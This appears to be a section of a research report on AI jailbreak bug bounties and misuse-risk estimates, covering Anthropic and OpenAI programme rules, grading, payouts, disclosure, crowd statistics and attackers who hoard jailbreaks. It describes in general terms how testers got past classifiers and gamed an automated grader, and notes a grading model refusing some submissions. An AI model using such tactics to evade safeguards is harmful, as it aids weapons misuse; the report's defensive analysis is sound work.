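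Even for long projects with a clear route, most of the inputs are expert guesses. The red team measures E(r), but specialists estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist and the chance of success without AI. No experiment can measure how long a would-be mass murderer keeps trying, yet in the example, doubling the mean persistence from 30 days to 60 makes the uplift 2.2 times as large. Misjudging persistence by that much is almost as serious as a red-team measurement that is wrong by a factor of two.

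The evidence on what an unsafeguarded model adds is also limited. Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with the help of either its own Beam model or a competitor's. The sample was small and one result was far from the rest, so the company concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. A five-hour planning exercise is also weak evidence about a project that lasts months. Anterola and colleagues review Anthropic's trials, in which measured uplift rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

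Generalists sometimes make better estimates than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions about a trial of AI help in the laboratory. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. If they are right, a developer can't assume that risk rises in proportion to skill. Respondents' estimates of outbreak risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, though this doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

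Catastrophes are too rare to show which estimates of misuse risk are accurate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Even at the higher figure, such an epidemic would occur about once in 67 years, so decades without one would hardly show which estimate was better. Anterola and colleagues call the numbers in biological risk models "structured expert priors" because there are no such attacks to check them against.

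Cyber attacks are common enough to supply real data, but risk estimates are still very uncertain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, drawing 100,000 samples from estimates by language models simulating experts. For current AI capabilities, the highest of its three figures for total risk is about 200 times the lowest. Raising the assumed capabilities to the top of the benchmarks only about doubles the middle figure.

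A developer can get more reliable results by comparing safeguards than by estimating deaths. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every result equally, so they cancel out when the developer compares two sets of safeguards on the same model. The factor of 2.6 in the example would be the same with two attempts a year or 200. Similarly, when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost estimate, the dollar figures changed but the ranking of the models did not. But a limit on expected deaths requires the absolute figure, which depends on the guesses about attempts and damage. A developer that uses such a limit should publish the range of results that its experts' estimates allow, and decide before the test at which point in that range it would stop a release.

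## How bug bounties for jailbreaks are set up

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and AI developers have adapted the practice to jailbreaks. Engineers can usually find the faulty code behind a security flaw, fix it and confirm that the fix works. Jailbreaks are harder to deal with because one may work only some of the time, similar ones may still work after the developer blocks it, and someone has to judge whether the model's answer was harmful enough to count. A bounty needs rules for all of this before testing starts.

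### What is in scope

When OpenAI opened a bounty for security flaws in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, as many companies still do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% of the companies pay for reports of security problems, and 36% have no public way to report one. Only 18% mention problems specific to AI. Jailbreaks come up 11 times in these policies, and only three companies accept reports of them. The number that accept them is probably higher, because ten companies run private programmes whose rules outsiders cannot see.

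The companies gave Piao and colleagues several reasons for excluding AI problems. OpenAI wrote in its policy that some "cannot be fixed directly". Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google's first point makes sense when a chatbot swears at a user who asked it to, but not when it helps someone make a weapon, because the victims are other people. The second is true, but a developer can still benefit from hearing about the jailbreaks it can block.

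In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which also excludes jailbreaks. It pays for reports of attacks that hijack another person's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions and bans. OpenAI handles jailbreaks in separate private programmes, each limited to one type of harm.

In August 2024, Anthropic invited people to look for universal jailbreaks in unreleased safeguards (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, 2024). It started a second programme in May 2025, then moved the participants to one for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). The current terms are in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI began with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and used nearly the same rules for GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025). It changed some of them for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which became an ongoing private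 programme in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | System tested | Test | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic: unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic: newer classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, open to the public | Eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000 |
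| May 2025 | Anthropic: unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak for the same four kinds of weapon | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Ten biological and chemical questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| March 2026 (current terms) | Anthropic: its most advanced released model and classifiers | A set of biological questions | $35,000 |
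| April 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 in its Codex Desktop app | Five biological questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | A fixed biological challenge | $50,000 |

A narrow scope keeps the work manageable because the developer can prepare one set of questions and one grader, and doesn't have to pay for thousands of examples of rude text. Broad contests can also produce little that is new. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) describes a contest in which OpenAI asked for any problematic output from ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought the entries revealed no new kinds of failure, but mainly blamed mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the contest. Because the prizes were so small, the result is weak evidence against broad bounties.

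The case for a wider scope is that people can cause serious harm in ways the developer did not list. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that every leading developer should at least pay for cases where a model substantially helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyber attacks. Anthropic's 2024 announcement covered cyber attacks, but its March 2026 terms cover only biology, though it later set up a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's April programme is limited to Codex Desktop, which is harder to defend. The limit gives all testers the same conditions, but someone seeking to misuse a model can choose whichever OpenAI product is easiest to jailbreak.

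### Who may enter

Anthropic received 800 applications for the programme it announced in 2024. According to Sharma and colleagues, it invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and record of ethical judgement. The invitees included professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. Only about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

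The active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using the hours participants reported, so it may be too high. The company therefore usually gives the more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours.

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, and anyone could take part. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count equals the number of people who passed the first question, so it seems to leave out everyone who failed it. If so, the share of people who passed all eight questions was lower than four in 339.

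The open format attracted almost as many hours of testing in a week as the invitation programme had in two months. It also produced a universal jailbreak, which the earlier programme had not. But the open format may not explain the jailbreak, because the two programmes tested different systems. The prototype in the invitation programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and Anthropic had made its classifiers much less restrictive by the time of the open programme.

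Anthropic has kept its later programmes invitation-only, saying it wants to respond to submissions quickly. Selection also lets a developer vet people before showing them its questions or explaining its safeguards, but it misses talented people who have no track record. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests giving such applicants a practice system without sensitive information and having a language model assess their attempts. This would cost little and test the relevant skill directly, though it would not show whether an applicant was trustworthy.

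### What counts as success

In the invitation programme, participants had to get answers to ten questions. Anthropic collected answers from an unsafeguarded model and listed the important points in them. A language model scored each submission against this list. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average unsafeguarded answer. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

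None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unsafeguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Cunningham and colleagues later tested newer classifiers for more than 1,700 hours and also found no attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight of their questions.

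These results are impressive, but the scoring affects them in both directions. Many of the best reports exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got the model to write very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. They also gave a random tenth of the participants' prompts to a model without safeguards, and only about 16% of its answers reached the half-detail mark. The participants had probably changed the questions so much that even a fully cooperative model would seldom have given a useful answer.

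Participants earned the bounty once an answer was half as detailed as the unsafeguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to improve it further. The figures for full detail may therefore understate what they could have achieved. A developer interested in fully detailed answers should pay more for them.

Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's six out of ten to illustrate, rather than estimate, the effect on a real project. They assume that a misuser has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, independently of the others, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a jailbreak works reliably on six kinds of question and never on the other four, a misuser whose project needs only those six kinds will get everything they need.

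The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with only four reports passing on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest. If the top prize requires an answer to every question, one very well-protected question can keep a participant from winning it, even if a misuser wouldn't need that answer. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection applies more to the headline result than to the bounty, which paid according to the number of questions answered.

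### Judging the public demonstration

Four people or teams answered all eight questions in the February 2025 demonstration, but Anthropic decided that only one had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another entry borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two gave detailed answers but did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The demonstration therefore had one success if only universal jailbreaks count, but four if the measure is whether a determined person can get all the answers. The second count is closer to what a misuser cares about, although a method that needs new work for each question is less useful to someone who copies it.

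The automatic grader also had faults. Anthropic used Claude to compare submissions with an unsafeguarded model's answers, and Claude refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a corrected grader, which would use a model without safeguards and could decode disguised answers, would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the affected participants had run the grader again. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

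The fault probably had little effect on who won, but it could have affected the measured effort. A participant who doesn't know that the grader has refused may abandon a method that works, or spend hours changing it. Anyone using a language model to grade dangerous answers should check in advance that the model's own safeguards don't interfere with the grading.

### One prompt and a clean chat

OpenAI's rules are stricter about the form of the attack. Its bounties require a single prompt that gets the model to answer all the questions in a new chat. OpenAI can easily check such a jailbreak by pasting it in, and a novice who found it online could use it the same way. But the rule excludes attacks that build up over a conversation or need a different prompt for each question, and a patient misuser could use either. The ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 bounties partly made up for this with a $10,000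 prize for the first team to get every question answered using several prompts. The GPT-5.5 terms drop that prize and mention only smaller awards for partial success, at OpenAI's discretion.

Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI also required jailbreaks to avoid triggering moderation. This is realistic for a long project, in which a misuser would probably lose their account after repeated flags, but less realistic for harms that need only a few answers. Anthropic's March 2026 terms do not require jailbreaks to avoid detection. One of the programme's stated aims is to find out whether the company's monitoring detects jailbreaks, which it can learn only if participants submit both those that are detected and those that are not.

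The GPT-5.5 bounty had five questions rather than ten. Fewer questions make the prize easier to win and reduce the work for everyone, but answering them all is weaker evidence that a jailbreak is universal. A method that works on 55% of the harmful requests in a domain has about a 5% chance of working on all five randomly chosen questions (0.55^5). With ten questions, it would have to work on about 74% of requests to have the same chance (0.74^10). Participants also know the questions and can adjust a prompt until it works on all of them. A developer could guard against this by keeping some questions secret and testing each winning prompt on those too.

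OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks and sets a different threshold for attacks that hijack someone's agent, which must work at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this far too high, since a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. That example falls outside the programme, but the argument is correct for any attack that people can repeat until it works.

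A developer needs some way to confirm a report and test its fix. Piao and colleagues found five companies that excluded AI problems because they could not reproduce them reliably. A less demanding rule would accept an attack if it succeeded at least once in 30 reruns. An attack that works one time in ten would pass about 96% of the time.

### How much to pay

Top prizes have risen quickly. Anthropic raised its top prize from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 by March 2026, and OpenAI doubled its prize to $50,000 in July 2026. OpenAI did not mention in its announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, so it could have raised the amount because nobody had, because too few skilled people were applying, or because it considered jailbreaks of its newer models more serious.

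Few participants earn anything close to the top prize. The invitation programme described by Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about working hours. The rest averages about $20 per hour of testing, or $12 to $28 across the confidence interval for hours worked. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues paid biology novices at least $28 an hour to answer test questions. Bounty participants also risked earning nothing, and many had specialist skills.

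The public demonstration initially offered no money. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a critic who complained that the community was working for free to increase Anthropic's profit. On 5 February, two days after the start, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes, and Anthropic also chose to pay the other two finishers, bringing the total to $55,000. This comes to about $15 per hour worked across all participants. If the four winning entrants spent 50 hours each, they earned an average of $275 an hour, while the other participants received nothing.

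The complaint about low pay is strongest for OpenAI's public programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that the programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post gives July 2025 as the starting date, but OpenAI announced the launch in March 2026, so the six rewards may have been made over a much shorter period. The small number of rewards could also mean that the systems were robust, which the post gives as the most likely explanation. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many reports it had rejected and why.

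Companies generally pay at least as much for AI vulnerabilities as for conventional flaws of similar severity. Piao and colleagues found 33 public programmes with information about rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Of these, 20 used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. However, no company's top reward for an AI vulnerability exceeded its top reward for a conventional flaw.

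Participants may also want to learn, build a reputation or find a job. Rethink Priorities recommends leaderboards and feedback to encourage them. But these rewards appeal most to people early in their careers, and confidentiality agreements make them less valuable because winners cannot show anyone their work. Established experts will probably want higher pay. Rethink Priorities suggests prizes of up to $100,000 for trusted testers with special access, and up to $1 million in a public programme run by an independent organisation.

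Paying for partial success keeps people working when the safeguards are strong. Nobody won the top prize in Anthropic's invitation programme, so an all-or-nothing bounty would have paid nothing for thousands of hours of work. Many participants would probably have stopped early, leaving the developer with less evidence. But a sliding scale also rewards people for collecting points from the grader, as the reworded questions and very long answers showed.

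### Paying only the first finder

In its 2025 and April 2026 terms, OpenAI promises the full prize only to the first person who finds a universal jailbreak. This rule limits the cost, prevents people from passing a jailbreak to friends who then claim the same reward, and encourages people to report quickly.

Paying only the first tester to find a universal jailbreak reduces the incentive to take part, especially when the safeguards are weak. Suppose 20 equally skilled testers each have a 30% chance of finding one, and the prize is $25,000. If every finder is paid, each tester expects to earn $7,500. If only the first is paid, the developer will almost certainly pay one prize, and each tester expects about $1,250. When the chance of finding a jailbreak is 1%, the expected earnings are $250 if every finder is paid and about $228 if only the first is. The rule matters little when jailbreaks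 are very hard to find. When they are easy to find, it saves the developer a lot of money but drives away testers who could have revealed how many people can get past the safeguards.

Anthropic's standing programme pays for each *novel* universal jailbreak, so a second participant can earn the full amount with a different method. This is better for finding several weaknesses, but participants have to trust Anthropic's judgement of what is new because they cannot see what others have reported. Anthropic also has sole discretion over whether the harmful information revealed is substantial enough. A small payment to everyone who independently finds a known jailbreak before it is fixed would reduce the risk for participants and show the developer how easy the method is to discover.

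### What testers may publish

OpenAI's and Anthropic's private programmes both require a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever participants submit.

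The main argument for secrecy is that a published universal jailbreak would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Secrecy also lets the developer reuse the same questions. But a jailbreak is less dangerous once it is fixed, and keeping it secret has drawbacks. Other developers may have the same weakness, since successful attacks often transfer between models. Researchers who need publications may stay away. Outsiders also cannot check whether a company has treated its testers fairly or fixed what they found.

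Rethink Priorities also warns that a bounty can pay people to keep quiet about examples of AI risk they would otherwise have made public. It recommends coordinated disclosure, in which the organiser publishes every submission it considers safe to release. Little of the text of jailbreaks involving weapons would be safe to release, but a developer could still publish the number of participants, the hours they worked, the results for each question and the general kinds of attack that succeeded. Sharma and colleagues published all of these without revealing a working jailbreak of a released system, which suggests that complete secrecy is unnecessary.

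A bounty can also spread dangerous knowledge. Hundreds of people practise getting past safeguards against weapons misuse, and anyone who succeeds knows a method that might work on questions outside the test. Anthropic reduced this danger in its invitation programme by choosing questions whose answers were not hazardous in themselves and by testing an unreleased system. Its public demonstration also used classifiers that were not yet protecting its products. A standing bounty on a released model lacks this protection, because every jailbreak works on the live product until the developer blocks it.

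A misuser can attack a released model without joining a bounty, so the programme adds danger mainly through features such as special access, feedback from a grader and an incentive for skilled people to look for jailbreaks. Rethink Priorities thought that trial programmes carried little risk with the models of 2023. It advised organisers to review the danger every year as models improved, and to stop if it became too great. That advice is more important now that models are more capable. If the danger grows, a developer could vet participants more carefully and give them less feedback before considering closing the programme.

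### Legal protection

People who look for jailbreaks break the rules that apply to ordinary users. They could lose their accounts, and in principle a company could sue them or report them to the police. Many disclosure policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI problems, compared with 18% of those that don't.

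A developer may worry that misusers will claim to be researchers when caught. It can address this by limiting safe harbour to people who register in advance and work through a designated account. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a special version of its latest model and classifiers, for authorised red teaming only. This separates testers from misusers in the logs. It does not help someone who finds a jailbreak by accident during ordinary use and hesitates to report it, so a developer also needs a safe harbour in its general disclosure policy.

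Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it cannot prevent a prosecution or protect a tester who used another company's model to develop the attack. Policies also tend to be vague about what the law requires. Piao and colleagues found that three quarters of the policies that required testers to obey the law but did not mention AI problems named no specific laws. This is a bigger problem when the test concerns weapons, because a tester may not know whether merely possessing an answer is legal. Choosing questions with harmless answers, as Anthropic did, also removes much of this risk.

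### Advice from the British government

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on applying the methods of vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they distinguish safeguard bypass bounty programmes from safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. In conventional security, a disclosure programme accepts reports without paying for them. It costs less than a bounty, and a developer could open one to everybody while keeping its bounty private. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it began accepting reports from anyone who saw a universal jailbreak for biological weapons posted on a public forum.

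The advice draws on AISI's work as a judge in a Gray Swan contest, its own tests of safeguards and the NCSC's research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies expect bounty and disclosure programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release and to encourage people to report problems responsibly. They also warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Their main recommendations are:

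- Put sound security management in place first. A developer that cannot handle reports properly may leave a known jailbreak working.
- Look for weaknesses internally and deal with them before launch. Otherwise the developer will pay outsiders for problems it could easily have found itself.
- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success looks like.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools for copying and sharing it.

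OpenAI's biological challenges largely follow the advice on scope, because participants can tell what the top prize requires, though the smaller awards are less predictable. Anthropic pays for a wider range of results on a sliding scale, but it grades them with an internal rubric, so participants may not know how much a partial jailbreak is worth. Anthropic could publish several past examples with the amounts paid, leaving out the harmful details.

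The NCSC and AISI leave some of the hardest choices open, including what incentives to offer, how public a programme should be and how companies should cooperate when an attack works on several models. They also ask how to judge the severity of a jailbreak when nobody knows where the model will be used. The same jailbreak could be minor in a chatbot with no dangerous capabilities and serious in a more capable model from the same company. If the company sets the prize before anyone has measured what the model can do, it may pay far too much for a jailbreak of the chatbot and far too little for one of the more capable model.

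## What a bounty shows that a red team before release cannot

A red team might have ten or fifty members, while a popular model may have millions of users. Few of those users want to cause harm, but Clymer and colleagues point out that anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who do. A developer therefore needs to know what a large and changing crowd will find, as well as how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak. A bounty gives some evidence of what the crowd will find, if the developer knows how many people tried and how hard they tried.

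### The effect of crowd size

Only one person has to find a universal jailbreak, because everyone else can copy the method. Suppose ten experts each have a 30% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If 10,000 ordinary users each have a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is above 99.9%. The crowd is more likely to produce a jailbreak, even though each expert is 300 times as likely to succeed as each user.

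A crowd also accumulates hours of attempts faster than a red team does. Suppose a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of attempts on average, no matter who makes them. Ten testers working 40 hours a week would find it in two and a half weeks, while 10,000 users each trying for an hour a week would find it in about 17 hours. Even if the red team measured the effort correctly, the jailbreak could still appear on the day of release.

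These examples assume that people succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the system has a 10% chance of containing a weakness that 1% of users can find, and that otherwise nobody can find anything. Each user's chance of success is still 0.1%, but the chance that anyone in the crowd succeeds is only about 10%. Real crowds probably fall between these cases, since many people copy the same public prompts but some bring unusual knowledge.

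A crowd can also miss what experts find. Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on a system in which a classifier that needs little compute decided which exchanges a stronger classifier should check. Participants sent 569,000 queries, but no jailbreak got answers to all the questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. Expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

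### What a lack of finds proves

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−λH), which falls to 5% when λH is about 3. If they find none in H hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/H per hour. This is the rule of three, which also applies to red-team results.

If a red team finds no jailbreaks in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of public attempts a month would produce about ten jailbreaks. To show that the same public effort would produce at most one a year, the developer would need 360,000 hours of testing without finding a jailbreak, or about 180 people working full-time for a year.

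The number of hours worked in the bounty is uncertain. Across the confidence interval that Sharma and colleagues give for it, the upper bound ranges from one universal jailbreak per 1,080 hours to one per 2,470. The first figure is safer to use.

Even an exact total can mislead if some hours test the safeguards much better than others. If people with no chance of succeeding worked 2,700 of the 3,000 hours, capable testers worked only 300, and the upper bound for people like them is one jailbreak per 100 hours.

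The formula also assumes that a tester's first hour is as productive as the fiftieth. If a jailbreak takes at least 30 hours of learning how a system behaves, 300 people who spend ten hours each will never find it, although they work 3,000 hours in total. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty, the average active participant spent about 26 hours. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar set of classifiers, the four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question took an average of 27 hours, according to the people who found them. The only such jailbreak for the next system took 100 hours. A developer should therefore report how many people worked for more than 30, 50 and 100 hours, as well as the total hours.

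Anthropic's public demonstration shows how quickly an upper bound on the success rate can fail. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they worked about 2,640 hours in the first five days, and the upper bound would have been one success per 880 hours. Over the next two days, they succeeded once per 260 hours. Even if half of the hours fell in those two days, the rate would have exceeded the earlier bound. Participants had had time to learn, and the offer of prizes partway through may have attracted more skilled people or made participants try harder.

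Cunningham and colleagues count vulnerabilities found per query because the amount of testing varied between their systems. Their newest system had one high-risk vulnerability (a jailbreak that worked on most of the questions) in 198,000 queries. Their version of the older classifiers had 13 in 695,000, almost four times the rate. This suggests an improvement but isn't conclusive, because at the older rate there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or fewer in 198,000 queries. The questions and rewards also changed between the tests, which makes the comparison less reliable.

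Queries are an imperfect measure of effort too, since a program can send thousands in an hour. Some people may also use their access for other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

A bounty that records neither hours nor queries can't put a bound on the effort a jailbreak takes, because an absence of reports could follow 10,000 hours of failed attempts or no attempts. Developers can count queries by giving participants separate accounts, and estimate hours by asking a sample of them how long they worked. Both are much harder in a fully open bounty, where people test through their ordinary accounts.

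### Evidence from software bounties

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) gives some idea of how finds in conventional bounties change over time. It analyses rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, the platform Anthropic later used for its bounty.

Bounty programmes usually saw a surge of discoveries in the first few weeks, followed by a decline roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On this curve, a programme that paid for 100 flaws in its first week would pay for about 40 in its tenth and 21 in its fifty-second. Programmes varied a lot. Twitter's received reports at an almost constant rate, while reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after its programme opened.

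Researchers also rarely found many bugs in the same programme. The frequency of a researcher's kth find was roughly proportional to 1/k^1.85, so tenth finds were only about 1.4% as common as first finds. Later finds paid more, but not enough to make up for their rarity, which gave researchers a reason to move to other programmes. Existing programmes received fewer reports in months when more new programmes opened.

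The total number of finds grew slightly faster than the number of researchers. It was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues' explanation for these patterns is that each person brings particular skills and ways of thinking, which soon stop producing new finds in any one piece of software. They recommend putting resources into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well. They also suggest drawing attention to major updates, which give researchers something new to examine.

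The data cover rewards, so they appear to leave out researchers who searched and found nothing, and they do not include hours worked. Programmes with many flaws may also attract more researchers, so recruiting more people might not increase finds as much as the comparison suggests.

People probably run out of ideas for jailbreaks. If a fixed group of invited testers starts sending fewer reports, the safeguards may have improved, or the group may have tried everything it knows. Bringing in new testers would help show which explanation is right. AI developers probably also compete for the same skilled testers, so one company's bounty could receive fewer reports because another company has launched its own.

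Other parts of the research apply less well to jailbreaks. Counting the flaws found is a reasonable way to measure a software bounty's success, because each flaw usually exposes only part of a system. But one universal jailbreak gets around the safeguards for a whole domain, so a bounty that finds 95 jailbreaks and misses five may leave someone misusing the model with almost as much help as before. The decline in software finds may also be partly due to successful repairs, whereas a variant of a repaired jailbreak may still work.

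The advice to favour newcomers also needs some adjustment, because jailbreaks often transfer between models and someone who has beaten several systems may be able to test a new one within minutes. A developer should both keep its most successful participants and recruit newcomers, especially if it runs a private programme. Maillart and colleagues note that selecting participants is costly and reduces the number of people searching.

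### Price as evidence

The size of an unclaimed reward is evidence of how hard a jailbreak is to find. Suppose the prize is $25,000 and skilled testers want at least $100 an hour. They would be willing to spend up to 250 hours on average to win it. If many of them have tried and nobody has claimed the prize, a jailbreak probably takes longer than that to find.

A prize can go unclaimed even if the safeguards are weak. Few people may be eligible, or those who are may dislike the confidentiality agreement or doubt that the developer will pay. A successful claim is much stronger evidence than an unclaimed prize, because it shows that at least one person could find a jailbreak and thought the reward worth claiming.

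An unclaimed prize is also evidence only about the kind of jailbreak it rewards. Sharma and colleagues' bounty required answers with at least half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's. Anthropic later multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer with at least 75% of that detail, which makes the absence of highly detailed jailbreaks slightly more informative.

A developer could learn more by varying the reward. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by the security researcher Andy Ozment for a reward that starts low and rises steadily until someone reports a flaw. Only the first person to report it gets paid, so anyone who waits for more money risks getting nothing. If $10,000 attracts no claims and $20,000 attracts one within days, the lowest reward that any finder would accept is probably between the two. This works best before release, because on a live product a jailbreak could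 remain usable while its finder waited for the reward to rise.

Price also determines whether a novice could buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one, so the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys those that a novice could afford. A novice with less than $30,000 cannot buy a working jailbreak that costs $100,000 but could buy one that costs $5,000. The novice could then skip the search, and the time the red team took to find a jailbreak would no longer measure how long the safeguards delay a novice.

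The latest top prizes at Anthropic and OpenAI are more than this novice could pay, so someone who cares only about money would earn more by reporting a qualifying jailbreak than by selling it to one such buyer. But jailbreaks are easy to copy, and a seller could earn $100,000 by selling the same one to 100 people for $1,000 each. Each sale makes the developer more likely to discover the method. That risk discourages sellers from finding too many customers but does not stop them from finding several.

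Buying jailbreaks on black markets would also mean paying criminals, who could go on selling the same jailbreak until the developer blocked it. A developer that found no jailbreaks for sale could not conclude that none existed, because sellers may deal only with people they know. Making a bounty easier to use is a safer way to compete with black markets. Maillart and colleagues recommend simple reporting and payment, so that researchers have less reason to risk a sale elsewhere.

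### Attackers who wait

Skilled attackers may have jailbreaks that they are not yet willing to use or sell. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a jailbreak becomes more valuable as models become more capable, while using it makes it easier for the developer to discover. An attacker may therefore do better to wait. The post describes a simple model of this choice, in which the expected value of waiting Δ months is:

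U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Here h is the half-life of the jailbreak in months, and τ is the number of months in which model capability doubles. The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works after the wait. The second is its value if it does, assuming that each doubling of capability adds the same amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

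If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. With the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months should wait 13 months, which makes the jailbreak's expected value about 1.9 times what it would be if used immediately. If the half-life is less than about three months, waiting does not raise the expected value.

If attackers behave this way, safeguards look stronger than they are, and an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence than it seems. The post also suggests that some capable groups have not yet tried to jailbreak models because the models are too weak to be useful to them. They could start when a better model appears, so a year without serious attacks on one model might not predict what happens to the next.

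The argument is plausible, but the post has no data on whether anyone is hoarding jailbreaks. The argument also assumes that an attacker has to choose between using a jailbreak now and using it later. If the developer's monitoring is poor, the attacker can do both. Some attackers need results now, and the value of misuse may level off as AI models become more capable. The argument is also more relevant to organised groups than to novice misusers, who would benefit only if one of these groups sold or published its jailbreak.

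Bounty participants can also wait to report a jailbreak. When OpenAI doubled its top prize in July 2026, anyone who had held back a jailbreak since April could have earned twice as much, if it still worked on the newer model. Developers should avoid announcing prize increases in advance.

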